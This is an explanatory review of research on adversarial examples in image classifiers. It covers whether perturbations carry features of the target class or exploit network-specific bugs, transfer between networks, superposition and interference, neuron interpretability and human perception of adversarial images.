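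New networks learned much less when the researchers replaced the photographs under the perturbations with noise. Accuracy was 28% to 33% on MNIST and 26% to 30% on Fashion-MNIST, but only about 10% on CIFAR-10, the same as guessing. The researchers suggest that noise may differ too much from natural photographs for the network to learn features that work on both. The failure also fits Zhang and colleagues' inference that a single-image perturbation forms features of its target only in combination with the photograph.

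### Training without labels

All these experiments train the new network by supervised learning, in which it learns to predict labels. Li and colleagues argue that real features should also help under other kinds of training. They point out that a network can learn to associate any meaningless pattern with a label if someone plants the pattern in the training data, so success at predicting labels is, by itself, weak evidence that a feature is real.

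The researchers tried three training methods that don't use labels. Contrastive learning teaches a network to represent two altered versions of the same picture similarly. Masked image modelling teaches it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion models learn to remove noise. After each kind of training, they used a linear classifier to predict the class from the network's internal representation. They divided its accuracy by the accuracy they got when training on the original photographs.

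On CIFAR-10, pictures filtered by a robust network kept at least 0.791 of the original accuracy under all four kinds of training, while pictures filtered by a standard network kept as little as 0.307. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, pictures filtered by a standard network kept 0.645 under supervised learning but only 0.141 with a diffusion model. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training.

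This weakens the original finding less than their title suggests. They used the filtered pictures from the other experiment, not the relabelled photographs, and the visible content of each filtered picture comes mostly from an unrelated photograph. A network that learns to fill in patches or remove noise has to reproduce what is visible, and preserving a faint pattern that matters only for the label does little to help with that. The low scores may therefore show only that these methods ignore non-robust features, which could still be present in real cars and dogs. A planted pattern also wouldn't help with unmodified photographs, whereas the features in the relabelling experiment did.

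Their results on transfer are harder to dismiss. Adversarial examples transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when both were ResNet-50s. If perturbations contained whatever makes a car recognisable to any capable network, the training method shouldn't matter so much. A perturbation towards "car" seems instead to contain what networks learn about cars when they are trained to distinguish cars from a fixed list of other classes.

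Such features can also mislead a network when no one has attacked it. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies ordinary test photographs on which robust networks do better than standard ones, and traces the standard networks' errors to non-robust features. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' definition, under which a useful feature only has to predict the class on average. A photograph of a dog could, by chance, contain some of the faint pattern that a standard network associates with cars.

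## Which successful attacks contain nothing of the target class?

The relabelling experiment used perturbations from ordinary PGD. Nakkiran changed the attack slightly and produced perturbations that fool a network just as reliably, but a new network trained on the perturbed images learns almost nothing about the target class. A flip from "dog" to "sports car" could come from either kind of perturbation.

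### Moving one network but not its copies

Nakkiran trained a network on CIFAR-10 as the one to attack, then ten more that differed from it only in their random starting weights. For a photograph $x$ with true class $y$ and target class $t$, the attack looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that minimises

$$L(f,\,x+\delta,\,t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

The first term is small when the attacked network $f$ outputs the target class, and the second is small when the other ten networks still output the true class. A change that moves all eleven networks towards the target lowers the first term but raises the second, so the attack favours changes that affect only $f$.

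Nakkiran measured transfer on freshly trained networks that were not used in the attack, and counted only cases where they predicted the attacker's chosen class.

| Attack | Success on the attacked network | Transfer of the target class | New network: true labels | New network: shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, $L_\infty$ budget 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Same budget, with the extra term | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
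| PGD, $L_2$ budget 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Same budget, with the extra term | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The extra term lowered the attack's success rate by at most one percentage point, but transfer almost disappeared. The last two columns come from the fixed-target version of the relabelling experiment, in which every picture of a dog is labelled "frog". With the extra term, the new network gave only 2.5% of ordinary photographs their true label, far below the 10% expected from guessing. It had learned from the visible content instead, so it usually gave the shifted label.

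Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with a larger network and added random targets. With random targets, the new network's accuracy was 62.0% for ordinary PGD and 11.3% with the extra term, about the same as guessing.

An attack found this way might still contain something of the target class. The second term rewards anything that keeps the ten other networks at "dog", so the attack might add faint signs of a car and cancel them with extra signs of a dog. But these would also cancel in the attacked network if it responded to both kinds of sign as its copies do, so whatever changes its answer to "car" must be specific to that network.

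### Fragile networks without fragile patterns

Nakkiran also designed a dataset in which no real pattern is fragile. Each picture is the size of a CIFAR-10 image and is either all black (−1) or all white (+1). Every pixel has random noise of up to 0.1, and 10% of the pictures have the wrong label. A classifier that checks whether the average pixel value is above zero separates black from white perfectly, even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9.

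Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these pictures until it gave 99.9% of them their assigned labels, including the wrong ones. The network was robust after one pass through the data, but by the end of training, a change of 0.01 per pixel (about 1.3 levels on the usual scale of 255) was enough to flip its label for nearly every test picture.

The damage comes from fitting the wrong labels. A black square labelled "white" differs from the black squares around it only in its pixel noise. To fit that label, the network must change its output steeply over a very short distance, and an attacker who starts from a nearby picture can exploit that steepness. The perturbation that turns "black" into "white" has almost nothing to do with whiteness, since a real white square is 200 times farther away.

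Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues proved a general version of this in *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020). Suppose most of the data lie in clusters of radius $\rho$, each containing a single class. With enough training examples, some of them mislabelled at random, every cluster will probably contain a mislabelled one. A classifier that fits all the training labels must get that example wrong, and every picture in the cluster is within $2\rho$ of it. For ten equally likely clusters and 10% wrong labels, their formula gives about 690 training examples for a 99% chance that the whole dataset is vulnerable.

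Photographs don't fall into ten tight clusters, so the theorem implies much less about them. But Sanyal and colleagues found mislabelled pictures in both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and adversarially trained networks failed to fit some of these. Removing the wrong labels wasn't enough to make a network robust. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) also reports that people's natural labelling mistakes do less harm than random ones. Label noise is therefore one source of fragility among several. Where it is the source, an attack could make a network classify a picture of a dog as an "automobile" by moving it closer to a picture of another dog that someone had mislabelled "automobile".

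Engstrom and colleagues accept these results, but reply that they claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so removing bugs from networks won't by itself end the problem. They add that the non-transferring perturbations support their account of transfer, because Nakkiran's set shows little transfer and little learning, which fits the trend across the five architectures they compared.

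The two sides therefore agree that both kinds of perturbation exist. But Nakkiran had to change the attack to get bugs, so this result doesn't show how often ordinary attacks produce them.

### A score for each perturbation

Crawford and colleagues estimated this with a score for individual perturbations. For each network they attack, they train four more in the same way from different random starting weights, and average the four sets of class probabilities. They then compare this average for the original image with the average for the perturbed one:

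$$JS_\Delta=\frac{JS\left(\tilde f(x)\,\|\,\tilde f(x+\delta)\right)}{\rho_{y,t}}$$

Here $\tilde f$ is the averaged output and $JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The denominator is the average distance between the outputs for ordinary images of the source class and those for the target class. A score of 1 means the perturbation changed the four networks' output as much as replacing a dog photograph with a car photograph would. A score near 0 means the perturbation hardly changed their output and the attack exploited something specific to the attacked network.

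Suppose the four networks normally give a dog photograph 98% for "dog" and 2% for "automobile", and the reverse for a photograph of a car. The score is about 0.08 if the perturbation lowers "dog" to 95%, and about 0.55 if it lowers "dog" to 50%.

The researchers ran 100-step targeted PGD on CIFAR-10 and scored only the attacks that succeeded. The table gives the share of those attacks that scored below 0.10, which is roughly the share that are adversarial bugs.

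| $L_\infty$ budget | Standard network | Sharpness-aware network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

For the standard network, most successful attacks are bugs at the smallest budget, but almost none are at 8/255. Crawford and colleagues conclude that bugs often need smaller changes than data features (patterns that really predict the class) do. They also conclude that gradient-based attacks tend to use data features when the budget is large enough. They expect this because predictive patterns influence the loss most during training.

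Bugs make up a smaller share of successful attacks as the perturbations grow, but their number rises at first. At 1/255 the network still classified 66.5% of test images correctly, so few attacks had succeeded. At 3/255 it classified only 3.7% correctly. Multiplying the share of bugs by the attack success rate gives bugs for roughly 18% of all test images at 1/255 and 36% at 3/255. At 8/255 they nearly vanish.

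The shares also depend on the cutoff. At 1/255, 23.1% of successful attacks score below 0.01 and 51.4% below 0.05, compared with 64.3% below 0.10. Crawford and colleagues say that bugs and feature-based attacks probably lie on a continuum.

A high score also doesn't prove that data features caused the flip. PGD normally runs all its steps, even if the label changes early. With a budget of 8/255, a bug might flip the label in the first few steps, and the remaining steps would then add features of the target to an image the network already misclassifies. Because the score describes the finished perturbation, identifying what first changed the label would require scoring the image at the step where it changed.

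### Networks with fewer bugs

Crawford and colleagues moved perturbed images slightly in random directions and found that the loss for the target class rose sharply around bugs, but gently around feature-based examples, much as it did around ordinary photographs. This led them to test sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method designed to find weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change a little.

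Sharpness-aware training more than halved the share of bugs at budgets up to 5/255. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the share at 3/255 fell from 34.7% to 0.2%. The training did not make the data features harder to change. To measure this, the researchers took gradients from the four other networks and recorded how large a perturbation had to be before it also fooled the network under test. On CIFAR-10, the average size was about 3.3 levels per pixel value for both the standard and the sharpness-aware network, and 13 levels for the adversarially trained one.

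Sharpness-aware training seems to remove many of the bugs while leaving the features about as fragile as they are in an ordinary network. Unlike adversarially trained networks, sharpness-aware ones could therefore be useful for studying what an ordinary network has learned about a class.

At 5/255, bugs affect fewer of the adversarially trained network's test images than the standard network's (roughly 4% compared with 14%), which fits Crawford and colleagues' description of the former as protected against bugs. At 8/255, they affect more of them (about 10% compared with less than 1%), because attacks on the standard network now use data features instead.

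Networks trained on robustly filtered pictures are much weaker than adversarially trained ones. In Crawford and colleagues' version of that experiment, accuracy under attack at 8/255 was 2.0% with filtered pictures and 61.6% with adversarial training. The weakness of the network trained on filtered pictures came mostly from non-robust features rather than bugs, since only 9.6% of the successful attacks on it scored below 0.10. It had learned those features again from pictures meant to exclude them.

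### Cropping and turning the picture

A second test needs only the attacked network. During training, Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped and slightly rotated the pictures and varied their colours, which pushes a network towards features that survive such changes. A perturbation that uses those features should also survive the changes.

They made two sets of targeted perturbations with a large budget of 16/255, one using ordinary PGD and the other adding Nakkiran's extra term, then applied the same random changes to both sets. After these changes, 95.1% of the ordinary PGD examples kept the target label and 4.5% returned to the true label. Of the non-transferring examples made with Nakkiran's term, only 3.9% kept the target label and 85.7% returned to the true one.

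This test is easy to run, but an attacker can defeat it. Many attacks in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a benchmark of over a hundred methods, compute their gradients on shifted, resized or rotated copies of the image. A bug made this way might survive cropping without containing anything of the target class. Crawford and colleagues also point out that the result depends on the strength of the random changes, and that the network must have been trained on them.

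### Testing one flip to "sports car"

When a perturbation makes a classifier label a single dog photograph "sports car", a researcher could test the result by training several copies of the classifier from new starting weights and giving them the perturbed image. If most also answer "sports car", the perturbation contains something that isn't specific to one set of weights. If they all still answer "dog", and a slight crop makes the original classifier answer "dog" again, the flip looks like a bug.

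The researcher should look at the copies' probability for "sports car" as well as the score. The score measures how far the copies' output has moved from the original in any direction, so a perturbation that only hid the dog, making the copies answer "cat" or "sofa", could score highly while containing nothing of a car.

A few copies may not be enough to tell whether a perturbation is a bug. Katzir and Elovici, in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021), attacked one CIFAR-10 network and tested the results on 100 others that differed only in their starting weights. On average, a perturbation produced the same wrong class in 23% of them. On MNIST, the average was only 2%. If each copy independently has a 23% chance of changing, four copies will all still output "dog" about 35% of the time, and the perturbation will look like a bug.

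Katzir and Elovici used an attack that stops very close to the boundary, which partly explains the low transfer rates. The boundary lies in a slightly different place in each copy, so an image that barely crosses it in one may fall short in another. In the 2013 MNIST experiments, enlarging the perturbations made them transfer far more often. A fair test should therefore include perturbations that push images well past the attacked network's boundary.

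Testing on other architectures makes failures even harder to interpret. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), Liu, Chen and colleagues found that targeted perturbations made for one ImageNet network produced the target class on another at most 4% of the time, even when they typically changed each value by 23 levels. By this test, nearly all of them would have been bugs. But when they attacked four networks at once, with somewhat larger changes, between 11% and 46% of the perturbations produced the target class on a fifth network.

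The choice of attack matters as much today. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, two attacks reached the target class every time on the network they were made for, but on a second architecture one succeeded in 6.2% of cases and the other in 80.5%. Perturbations that worked on both networks evidently existed, but the first attack usually failed to find them.

A perturbation can also fail to transfer because the second network never learned the feature that the perturbation changes. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) illustrates this with two models trained on separate parts of the input. Both could be accurate and vulnerable to perturbations, but a perturbation made for one would not affect the other. If one network recognised sports cars by their wheels and another by their windscreens, a perturbation that added faint wheels would fool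 only the first.

In a more extreme case, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) trained ten CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their random seed (*Understanding Adversarial Transfer*). Perturbations of the pixels transferred between the networks. Perturbations added directly to one network's internal values worked just as well on that network but mostly didn't transfer. Two networks can compute the same answers from differently arranged internal values. When they do, a push along one network's direction for "automobile" points in an almost random direction in the other, so failure to transfer is weaker evidence than success.

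A perturbation could also fool every copy without containing anything of the target class. Crawford and colleagues' copies share their training pictures, architecture and training method. If the training set contains a dog mislabelled "automobile", every copy may memorise it, and a perturbation towards that picture could fool them all. Training the copies on different photographs would rule this out, but it would not rule out quirks that come from the training method. Li and colleagues found that perturbations transfer poorly between training methods, which suggests that much of what they use is specific to one method.

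## What does the perturbation change inside the network?

Researchers have to examine a network's activations, the values its layers compute between the pixels and the logits, to see how a change of a few brightness levels becomes a high score for "sports car". Testing the perturbation on copies of the network can show whether it exploits something they share, but not how it produces that score.

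### Reading the class at every layer

When a photograph of a dog is attacked so that a network classifies it as a car, the network's activations could become slightly more car-like in every layer, or they could still indicate a dog until just before the end. To find out which happens, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, trained linear probes on the layers of a ResNet152, a very deep classifier, while keeping its weights fixed. A linear probe is a small classifier that computes one weighted sum per class from a single layer's activations to show which class they indicate.

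The researchers then ran 128 attacks against the full classifier on CIFAR-10 photographs, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The probes' accuracy on the attacked photographs fell only slightly before the last few layers, and the average probability of the target class rose only in those last layers. Through most of the network, the activations for a photograph of a dog attacked towards "car" still indicate a dog.

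But the middle layers are easy to fool when an attack targets them. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked the probe on a single layer, that probe's accuracy dropped to 0%, whether the layer was early, middle or late. Each attack mainly affected layers near the one it targeted. An ordinary attack targets the final output, and its loss has no term for what a probe would predict from an earlier layer.

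If the perturbation added strong signs of a car, the probes in the middle layers should have responded to them, but they could miss faint signs. Suppose a probe's car logit is 8 below its dog logit and the perturbation raises it by 3. The probability of "car" then goes from 0.03% to 0.7%, which would barely show in an average. So the attacked dog image doesn't produce strong signs of a car in the middle layers, but it may produce faint ones.

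Fort and Lakshminarayanan also built a classifier that combines the readings from many layers and takes in each picture at several resolutions. Attacks on this classifier changed pictures in ways that people could recognise as the target class. Ordinary perturbations may therefore look like static partly because they only have to fool the last layers. However, perturbations that the researchers built by adding together patterns at different resolutions also looked recognisable, so using several resolutions may explain more of the effect than combining layers does.

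### Superposition and interference

The probes locate the change without explaining how such a small perturbation causes it. One proposed mechanism is superposition, the representation of more features than a layer has dimensions. Researchers who study the inside of networks often assume that each feature has its own direction in the space of a layer's activations. The activations $h$ are then a sum of these directions $v_i$, each multiplied by the strength $a_i$ of its feature in the image:

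$$h=\sum_i a_i v_i$$

A layer with 512 values can have at most 512 directions at right angles to one another. An ImageNet classifier such as ResNet-18 computes 1,000 class scores from 512 values, so even its class directions can't all be perpendicular. The network can still distinguish its features because most of them are absent from any one image.

To read the strength of feature $j$, a later layer measures how far the activations point along $v_j$. If every direction has length 1, the reading is

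$$v_j^\top h = a_j+\sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

The first term is the feature itself. The second is interference, which comes from every other active feature whose direction overlaps with $v_j$.

In an example with invented numbers, a real sports car gives a reading of 1.0 along the sports-car direction. Fifty unrelated features, such as fur, grass and brick textures, each overlap that direction by 0.1, some positively and some negatively. A typical dog photograph contains four of the fifty at full strength, so they add at most 0.4 to the reading. The network can remove this interference by subtracting 0.4 from every reading and setting negative results to zero, which leaves 0.6 for a real sports car and zero for the dog.

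An attacker shifts each of the fifty features by 0.2, up if its overlap is positive and down if it is negative. Each shift adds 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 to the sports-car reading, so together they add 1.0, as much as a sports car would, even though the perturbation hasn't added any evidence of a car. Shifts of the same size with random signs would typically change the reading by about 0.14, which the subtraction would remove.

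This is the same arithmetic as in the linear account from Goodfellow and colleagues, with features in place of pixels. It doesn't explain why an attack would shift fifty unrelated features instead of adding the sports-car feature directly. If the fifty directions are perpendicular to one another, the shifts move the activations a distance of about 1.4, whereas adding the sports-car feature would move them only 1.0. But the attacker can change activations only by changing pixels, so interference is the better method only if the unrelated features are much easier to shift that way. The example doesn't show whether they are.

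### Making a small network pack more features

Elhage and colleagues made this argument in 2022 and tested it on very small networks, where they knew exactly which features the data contained. Gorton and Lewis extended the work in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), adding that the effect can build up over several layers, because false readings in one layer become inputs to the next, where an attacker can use them to create more.

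Gorton and Lewis's toy network compresses 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then tries to reconstruct all 100. If every feature is present in every example, the network doesn't use superposition. As the features become rarer, it represents more of them, because features that seldom occur together seldom interfere. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 such networks, with features present between 100% and 10% of the time, and attacked each with perturbations a tenth as long as an average input. The networks that represented more features per hidden unit were more vulnerable. The trend dipped once, where the networks arranged their features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and the researchers don't explain the dip.

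Making features rarer also changes the data, so the rise in vulnerability could have another cause. A network that represents more features gives an attacker more features to use, whether or not they overlap. Gorton and Lewis therefore tested the reverse direction by keeping the data the same and training the networks on a mixture of ordinary and attacked examples. This lowered both the networks' vulnerability and the number of features they represented per hidden unit. In one comparison, the average interference between features was about twice as large in the non-robust network as in the robust one.

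The robust networks were often harder to attack than expected from their level of superposition. The researchers suspect that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

Their feature count also doesn't carry over to an ordinary image classifier. It is the sum of the squared weights, since each feature the toy network learns has a weight vector of length close to 1. In many classifiers, doubling a layer's weights would quadruple the count without changing which class scores highest. The count is meaningful in the toy network because the same weights compress and reconstruct the features, so doubling them would ruin the reconstruction.

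### The ResNet18 experiment

For ResNet18, a real network, Gorton and Lewis had to use an indirect measure. They trained sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn a large dictionary of features and approximate a layer's activations using a few of them at a time. The more features a layer packs together, the harder it should be to approximate its activations with a fixed number of features.

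Gorton and Lewis compared an ordinary ImageNet network with three adversarially trained ones, with $L_2$ training budgets of 1, 3 and 5. For the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. They conclude that robust training reduces superposition, and say they can't think of anything else that would lower the reconstruction error.

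Dropping non-robust features would explain the ResNet18 result as well as superposition does. In the model from Tsipras and colleagues, a robust classifier ignores 10,000 weak features that an ordinary one uses. A real network that dropped its non-robust features would have fewer features to represent, so an autoencoder could reconstruct them more easily. The network would also be harder to attack because the fragile features were gone. Separating the two explanations would require changing superposition directly in a real network, which Gorton and Lewis acknowledge they have no way to do.

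They also counted how many dictionary features were active for ordinary and attacked images, using 100,000 images of each kind:

| Part of ResNet18 | Ordinary images | One-step attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

PGD raised the count by 12% to 39% in the stages up to stage 3 and nearly tripled it in stage 4. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's probes also changed most near the end of the network. An attack that works through interference should activate many features at once, so the increase supports the superposition account. But the count doesn't identify the features, and some of the 225 extra ones could detect wheels and windscreens.

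The autoencoders could also have produced part of the increase. They learned their dictionaries from ordinary images, and an autoencoder that can't find the right feature for an unfamiliar pattern may use many wrong ones. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give some reason to trust autoencoders on attacked images. They replaced the activations in one layer of a CLIP model with an autoencoder's reconstruction, then ran the rest of the network on it. In layers 2, 5 and 8, at least 98% of attacks still succeeded, so the reconstruction had kept whatever made them work. In layer 11, the last layer, 89% still succeeded.

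### Predicting which perturbations work

Stevinson and colleagues also tested interference in a setting where they knew the correct answer after every perturbation. Each example in their synthetic task is a list of numbers, each counting as evidence for one class. The correct class is the one with the most total evidence. The network must compress this evidence into fewer dimensions than there are classes before it answers. An attack succeeds only if the network's answer changes and the correct class doesn't.

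The network is linear, so the researchers could work out the best attack exactly. For an $L_2$ budget, the perturbation that most increases the lead of target class $t$ over source class $s$ is

$$\delta\propto W_e^\top(w_t-w_s)$$

where $W_e$ is the matrix that compresses the input, and $w_t$ and $w_s$ are the directions of the two classes in the compressed space. The attack changes each piece of evidence according to how far its class's direction points from source to target.

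In one of their examples, three classes, here called "dog", "sports car" and "teapot", share two dimensions. Dog has direction (1, 0) and sports car has direction (0, 1), so the attack from dog to sports car follows the difference, (−1, 1). Teapot is the uninvolved class.

- If the teapot direction is (0.71, 0.71), it has no overlap with (−1, 1), and the attack leaves the teapot evidence alone.
- If the teapot direction is (0.71, −0.71), the overlap is −1.41. The attack lowers the teapot evidence even more than the dog evidence, which has an overlap of only −1.

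The largest part of the second perturbation would be the removal of a teapot from an example that may never have contained one.

The perturbations that PGD found were very close to the predicted ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. This match is limited evidence for the role of superposition, because PGD follows the gradient, which in a linear network has nearly the predicted form with or without superposition. The experiments that varied the compression are better evidence. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attack attempts failed. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight.

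### Shared arrangements and transfer

Results from the same task help explain why attacks transfer between networks. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starting weights on three kinds of data. Attacks made for one network worked on another only 5% of the time when the pieces of evidence occurred independently, 33% when the evidence for certain pairs of classes tended to occur together, and 98% when the classes formed a ring and the evidence for neighbouring classes tended to occur together.

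Features that often occur together would often interfere with each other, so training pushes their directions towards arrangements that limit this interference. Many arrangements are possible when the features are independent, and each network learns a different one. Strong correlations between features leave practically only one arrangement, although the whole arrangement may be rotated from one network to another.

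A rotation doesn't affect the attacker's pixels, because it preserves every overlap between directions. But it changes the network's internal values, which fits Gupta and colleagues' finding that perturbations of those values mostly didn't transfer.

### Interference in trained image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the class scores. For each attack, they compared how strongly the perturbation pushed towards or away from each class with the push predicted from the overlaps in the last layer. They excluded the source and target classes because those would match automatically. In one example, an attack from "truck" to "automobile" also suppressed "horse" and promoted "ship", as predicted.

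| Dimensions for ten classes | Average overlap between classes | Correlation between prediction and attack | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack, budget 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Interference in the last layer clearly shapes the attack when that layer is very narrow. This is partly unavoidable, because with only two dimensions, any movement towards the target class changes the scores of most other classes in a fixed way. With ten dimensions, the overlaps between classes predict very little about the attack.

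Stronger weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, can also produce this effect without a narrow layer. The researchers trained networks with 384 dimensions before the class scores. When they strengthened weight decay, the number of dimensions that the network actually used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

The last column of the table is a problem for the idea that this interference causes the vulnerability. The network with two dimensions had five times as much overlap between classes as the network with ten, yet it kept about 20% of its correct answers under attack, compared with 15% for the network with ten. Stevinson and colleagues use the same figures to argue that compression doesn't just make a network worse at everything, since accuracy on blurred and noisy pictures fell along with ordinary accuracy, while accuracy under attack stayed low throughout.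 That may be right, but something other than overlap between classes must make the ten-dimensional network fragile. It could be interference in earlier layers, which this experiment didn't measure. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not necessary.

### Interference or features of the target?

If attacks work by interference, a perturbation towards "sports car" may consist mostly of faint traces of other things. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, it contains patterns that real sports cars have. Three kinds of evidence might distinguish these accounts.

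The first test of the superposition account is the width of the network. If narrow layers force more features into fewer dimensions, deep and narrow networks should be easier to fool than shallow and wide ones of the same size and accuracy. Huang and colleagues found in 2022 that they were harder to fool. This counts against the superposition account to some extent, though the feature account doesn't obviously predict it either. A defender of superposition can reply that two networks with the same features and the same total number of neurons should have about the same amount of superposition, however those neurons are arranged. But the arrangement matters because each layer has to pass on the information that later layers need, and a narrow layer has fewer neurons to do it with.

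Transfer between networks is less useful for deciding between the two accounts, because both predict it. Networks trained on similar photographs could learn the same predictive patterns, or arrange their features in the same way and so have the same overlaps.

The relabelling experiment is the hardest to explain by superposition. Suppose a perturbation towards "car" contained only traces of fur, grass and brick that happened to overlap with the car direction in one network. A new network trained on such pictures would learn to label this mixture "car". Real cars don't contain the mixture, so the new network should do no better than chance on them. Ilyas and colleagues' networks did much better than chance, even with fixed targets.

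Gorton and Lewis answer that attacks contain interfering combinations of circuits that are useful in themselves, and that a new network can learn from these. This could work if the overlaps aren't accidental. Stevinson and colleagues' image classifiers arranged the classes similarly from one training run to the next, with classes that look alike, such as "cat" and "dog", closer together. If the car direction overlaps with features of trucks, roads and shiny metal, a perturbation that adds traces of all three contains information about cars. But then the perturbation contains features that help predict the target class, as Ilyas and colleagues said, and superposition only describes how the network stores them.

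Nearly every network may pack its features and so have some accidental overlaps that an attacker can exploit. Adversarial examples could then be very common and still be bugs. These overlaps would vary from one training run to the next, so perturbations that used them wouldn't transfer, and a new network trained on them wouldn't learn anything about the target. Nakkiran's perturbations have these properties, and many of the small-budget attacks that Crawford and colleagues classified as bugs may too, though it's untested whether interference caused those attacks. The relabelling result makes it unlikely that accidental overlaps explain most ordinary attacks at larger budgets.

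### If single neurons are understandable

Part of the case for superposition came from neurons that seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In October 2026, Cammarata disputed that evidence in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, the image network on which researchers built much of the original case. A well-known example from that network seemed to show a car feature spreading into a set of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata, who helped find the example, now says that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons.

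Cammarata also changed the network's architecture, without changing its size or training data, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. When the network had less room, its neurons covered broader categories, such as cars in general instead of one kind of car. They didn't combine unrelated things, although superposition predicts that they would.

Evidence from language models also supports this. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once to a language model's output in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and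 colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a language model's activity as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders do. Lewis, who wrote the 2025 paper on superposition with Gorton, also co-wrote *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which presents neurons as sparse, predictable units that a short text can describe.

InceptionV1 is another name for GoogLeNet, the network that classified a panda as a gibbon. If Cammarata is right that its neurons don't mix unrelated concepts, a network can be easy to fool without such mixing. That would weaken the version of the superposition account in which attacks exploit neurons that mix unrelated concepts.

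It wouldn't rule out interference entirely. Two neurons with one clear job each can still affect the next layer in overlapping ways, and a network with 1,000 classes but only 512 values before the class scores has overlapping class directions however readable its neurons are. An attack may also depend on small shifts in many neurons, whereas a neuron's job is easiest to see when the neuron is strongly active. Cammarata notes that the share of neurons with one job depends on how much weak activations count, although these are mostly responses to related things.

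The number of neurons a network uses may matter too. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open language models need for each token (a word or part of a word) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number grew about twentyfold. If image networks are similar, an attacker could have thousands of readable neurons to shift slightly in the direction that helps the attack.

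Cammarata's two versions of InceptionV1 would make a good test of whether mixed neurons cause the vulnerability. If the version with readable neurons were much harder to fool than the original at the same accuracy, mixed neurons would be a likely cause. If both were equally easy to fool, the cause would have to be something the change in architecture left in place, such as overlap between directions or fragile patterns in the photographs themselves.

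## Do people perceive the target class too?

People learn to recognise cars without ImageNet, gradient descent or a fixed list of classes. If a perturbation towards "sports car" also made people more likely to choose that answer, it would have to contain something that isn't specific to neural networks, which tests on copies of a network can't show.

If people miss a perturbation, that doesn't necessarily mean they recognise objects differently from the network. Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, point out that people's eyes may not be sensitive enough to small differences in contrast.

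The answer also depends on which response counts as perceiving the target class. People might guess the network's label when told that a machine gave a surprising answer. They might favour the target class slightly more often than chance, perhaps without noticing. Or they might see the target class, and call the dog photograph a sports car without prompting. Researchers have tested all three, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

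### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone ran eight experiments with 1,800 people. In most of them, participants learned that a machine had given some pictures surprising labels, and had to guess those labels. Many of the pictures were the seemingly meaningless fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues. The rest were handwritten digits with some pixels changed, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer-rendered objects with altered textures.

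Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many participants agreed with the network more often than chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) used the same data to calculate how often participants agreed with the network on average.

| Pictures and task | Chance | Average agreement | Participants above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, network's label or a random one | 50% | 74.2% | 98% |
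| Fooling images, network's first or second choice | 50% | 61.6% | 91% |
| Fooling images, guess the machine's answer from 48 labels | 2.1% | 10.1% | 88% |
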